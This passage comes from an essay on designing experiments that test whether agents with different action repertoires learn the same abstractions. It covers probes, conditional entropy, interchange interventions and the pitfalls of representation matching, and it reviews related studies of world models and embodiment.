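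Ostrovski and colleagues blame the gaps in the data. A skilled player rarely makes certain moves, so the passive network has little evidence about them. It may overestimate their value, and it can't correct the error by trying them. The problem disappeared when the passive network learned from equal amounts of its own experience and the other network's.

In a further test, the two networks shared every layer except the last, and the passive network trained only its own last layer. The passive network then played as well as the active one. The active network's representation was evidently good enough for a passive learner to use, so bad play by a yoked agent doesn't prove that it can't tell two situations apart. More random moves in the recordings also helped, which is a good reason to have the recorded agent press its buttons at random.

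Biologists face a similar problem when they restrain an animal to measure its brain activity. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) recommends treating the animal's control over what it senses as an experimental variable and comparing results with and without restraint.

### How to measure a variable inside a network

In the box experiment, the memory could consist of a few on–off units that researchers can read directly. In a larger network they would need a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict one agent's variable from the other's memory. The probe gives probabilities, and its average error in bits on new rounds is an upper limit on the conditional entropy. For example, if a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a probe that guesses it correctly 89 per cent of the time, and assigns 89 per cent probability to each guess, has an average error of about half a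 bit. Because the error is only an upper limit, a weak probe makes two agents look more different than they are.

Researchers also have to check that the agent uses the information the probe finds. Suppose Alice saw a = 1 in one round and a = 0 in another. The researchers copy the part of her memory that seems to hold a from the second round into the first, and tell her to press the button if the lamp will light. If she uses that part of her memory, she will not press the button, even though pressing it would have worked. The share of swaps that have the expected result is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the theory behind this method, which applies the consistency condition to the inside of a network. The swaps should cover both the parts of the network that make forecasts and those that choose actions, since Garcin and colleagues found that the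 two can keep different information.

The natural latent conditions can also be checked in bits. For a learned variable V and observables X₁ and X₂, the redundancy error is the larger of H(V | X₁) and H(V | X₂). The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once V is known. If X₁ and X₂ are the two left-hand dials, both errors are 0 for a. If each observable instead combines one left-hand dial and one right-hand dial, a is still redundant, but its mediation error is 1 bit because the observables also share b. In that case, only the pair (a, b) satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents to make the same predictions about the same observables, which the agents here can do because they all see the same dials.

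### Different selections or crossing groupings

A gap of 1 bit between Alice and Bob doesn't show whether they selected different items from a shared list or have groupings that cut across it.

With the dials, we can list the natural latents before training any agent. The natural latent between the left-hand dials is a, and between the right-hand dials it is b. Carol's bit d, which is 1 if a and b differ, isn't a natural latent however we divide the dials into two groups. The list therefore includes a and b but not d. In the sealed box, nothing favoured one pair of bits over another.

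| Variable the agent keeps | Bits unknown given a | Bits unknown given b | Bits unknown given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob's b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol's d | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing each of these agents with the list can distinguish the two kinds of difference, because Alice and Bob each keep one listed item whole, while Carol's variable mixes two items and preserves neither. Comparing the agents with one another can't, because any two of them differ by exactly 1 bit in each direction.

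Carol is therefore the most interesting agent. She could remember a and b and work out d when she needs it, but she would lose an extra tenth of a point. If she remembers only d, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that she must have used a and b to calculate it while the dials were lit. That is a reasonable point about how she perceives the box, but d is still the only summary she keeps. The last column of the table can't settle this, because if the list is complete, every variable is a function of the whole list. The researchers should decide beforehand that a variable counts as a selection only if it can be computed from one or a few whole items and those items can be computed from it.

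### What each account predicts

Memory use is penalized in the box, so simple arithmetic is enough to show that an efficient Carol keeps d. Researchers can therefore use the box to check whether the measurements find the right answer, but not to decide between the accounts. They need a richer world for that, one where nobody knows in advance what an efficient agent would keep, such as a simulated workshop with doors, levers, liquids and tools. They could derive the list from recordings in which random outside forces move things around, and then assign repertoires to agents at random.

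In the table below, the "gap" is the conditional entropy between two agents, minus what is usual for agents with identical repertoires.

| Comparison | Observer-independent account | Action-relative account |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repertoires | No gap | No gap |
| Nested repertoires | Little or no gap between capable agents | A gap in one direction only |
| Crossing repertoires | Little or no gap between capable agents; weaker ones hold different listed items | A gap in both directions, often with variables that match no listed item |
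| Same recordings, different actions to perform | Little or no gap between capable agents | A gap that follows the actions |
| Broader goals that don't require the other agent's distinctions | The gap shrinks as capability grows | The gap stays |
| Broader goals that do require them | The gap closes | The gap closes |
| A chance of getting the other agent's actions | The gap closes, and all agents learn listed items easily | The gap closes once the chance is high enough to repay the memory |

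The fifth row matters most because it meets Wentworth's condition that agents be generally capable, without forcing them to agree through the choice of goals. The third row tests a prediction he made in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, that even weak agents will draw on a discrete set of abstractions. Many capable agents with variables like Carol's would count heavily against it.

The box again gives exact numbers for the last row. Suppose there is a chance q that Alice finds button Q in place of P when the time comes to decide. If she finds Q, she will certainly decide correctly if she knows b, but only half the time if she doesn't. Remembering b therefore gains her q/2 points on average. She loses a tenth of a point for remembering it, so she should start to remember b when q rises above 20 per cent.

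Wentworth's claim is about what agents can learn when they need it, so the experiment should also measure that. After training, the researchers could give one copy of Alice button Q and another copy button R, and count how many rounds each needs to learn to use its button well. Networks may find "the bits differ" harder to learn regardless of their history, so a single comparison would prove little. The hypothesis predicts that agents with all kinds of repertoires will find the same variables easy to learn. If the order of difficulty depends on which actions an agent used before, that favours the action-relative account.

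*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) offers a way to run this part of the test. Its agents face a series of tasks with different sets of actions. Before learning each task, an agent tries the new actions without reward to learn what they do.

### How the test can mislead

A probe can find information that an agent never uses. A network given a picture of a door may carry details of the bolt through several layers before discarding them, and a probe placed early enough will find them. *RecMorph* (2026) shows that the position of the probe can greatly change the result. It describes a single network that controls robots with many different bodies and passes information between each robot's limbs. A probe could identify which robot the network was controlling 84 per cent of the time before this exchange and 61 per cent afterwards, while a probe for the robot's next action went from useless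 to moderately accurate. Someone who probed only before the exchange would conclude that the network's representations depended much more on the body than someone who probed only after it.

Swapping parts of the memory helps with this problem, but it relies on a map from the network's activity to the variables researchers think the network represents. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be as complicated as researchers like, they can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof makes a few assumptions, notably that every layer of the network still distinguishes all the inputs.

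That assumption explains how our experiment could go wrong. If Bob's network still distinguishes everything he saw on the dials, an unlimited probe can calculate a from its activity, even if Bob only ever uses b. The conditional entropy would then be 0 for almost any two agents. A strict memory limit prevents this in the box, but large networks have more memory than they need.

Sutter and colleagues also show that the problem arises in practice. They had language models read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and name the receiver. With a flexible map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models with random settings. The flexible map also worked on small models that had failed to learn the task. With a *linear map*, which can only rotate the network's activity, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

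The flexible map failed on test sentences with names that weren't in its training data, so testing on unfamiliar material is a useful safeguard. An ordinary split into training and test data isn't enough, though, because the map worked on new sentences with familiar names.

Too rigid a map causes the opposite error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects shared a relation, meaning that the objects were the same in both pairs or different in both. Researchers couldn't match individual units to the steps of the obvious algorithm because the network spread each piece of information over many units. They first had to translate the network's activity into other coordinates.

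Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be. The best approach is probably to fix a linear map as the main test, report results for several other maps, and apply each map to untrained networks too. If the untrained networks match as well as the trained ones, the result is not evidence of what the agents learned.

Agents can also agree because they share earlier training, which may introduce human categories. The networks in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, for example, started with pretrained image features. It is safest to start every agent from random weights, though this limits how complex the world can be.

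Two networks may also differ only in form. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) reports that a network that learned to count while also predicting a robot's movements developed a smoother internal code, even when the movements were arbitrarily related to what it saw. A similarity score might reflect this change even if the network still distinguished the same numbers. Conditional entropy is unaffected by such differences in form.

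Whoever designs a small world largely decides the result, and this is the hardest problem to avoid. Four dials put a and b on the list, and a button that responds to their difference produces Carol. A designer who left out button R would find only selections from the list. To reduce this influence, a supporter of each account could design half of the worlds. The experiment could also use simulators that other people built for other purposes, with repertoires drawn at random from all the actions the simulator allows.

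### The closest existing experiments

The driving experiments of Ricciardi and colleagues are still the closest match, although the changes to the agents' actions were slight. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses the same game with the same changes to the commands, and also compares the agents' internal codes directly, over about 800 matching frames. The codes looked unrelated until the researchers described each frame by its similarity to other frames, which made matching frames clearly similar. However, the agents in this comparison had learned on grass of different colours, so the comparison doesn't show how a change in actions affects the code.

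In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agents play a game in which they sort pieces into four buckets. Some choose a position on the board and a bucket, which gives 144 possible actions. Others choose a piece and a bucket, which gives 36 actions when there are nine pieces. The two groups also see the board differently, so the experiment doesn't vary only the actions. And because both sets of actions let an agent put any piece in any bucket, the agents' action-relative partitions shouldn't differ anyway.

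Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, compared models that only read text or look at captioned pictures with an agent that acts. The agent could turn, move forward, pick things up, drop them and open doors in a small simulated room. It learned to follow 108 instructions, such as "go to the red ball", by imitating a program that could already follow them. Its representations of the instructions matched those of several large language models fairly well, scoring 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1, close to how well the language models matched one another.

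This gives some support to the observer-independent account, because the agent had learned the meaning of the words only through action. But the 108 instructions are all the combinations of six phrases, six colours and three objects. Any system that processes them is likely to represent "go to the red ball" and "go to the red box" similarly, since they share most of their words. The experiment also used only one set of actions, and part of the agent's visual system had learned from labelled photographs.

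Other studies have better controls but vary something else. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) trains three separate models for each condition and compares methods using the same recordings, tasks and planner. It tests whether information about actions helps a model to plan, but doesn't vary the repertoire of actions between models. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) covers very different bodies, and finds that a network's internal codes for them form separate clusters for two-, four- and six-legged robots. But a single network controls all the robots, and the codes describe the robots' own movements, so we would expect them to depend on the body under either account.

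*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. Its model learned a general vocabulary of changes from ordinary videos, which have no common body in them. A small added network then translated a robot's commands into this vocabulary, and the model could plan for the robot almost as well as models trained on data from that kind of task. Agents with different bodies can therefore use the same description of change. But the model learned this description from everyone's videos at once, so the result doesn't show whether each agent would have formed it alone.

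*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes a test that would control more of this. Models would learn from videos of people, then adapt to new robots with equal amounts of data and computing. The researchers would hold back one kind of body and one class of tasks for the final test. The paper predicts that the models will succeed where the new robot affects objects in the same way, and fail on tasks that look similar but require different movements. That pattern would fit the action-relative account, but the test measures how well skills carry over to a new body, and two robots could fail to share skills even if they form the same abstractions.
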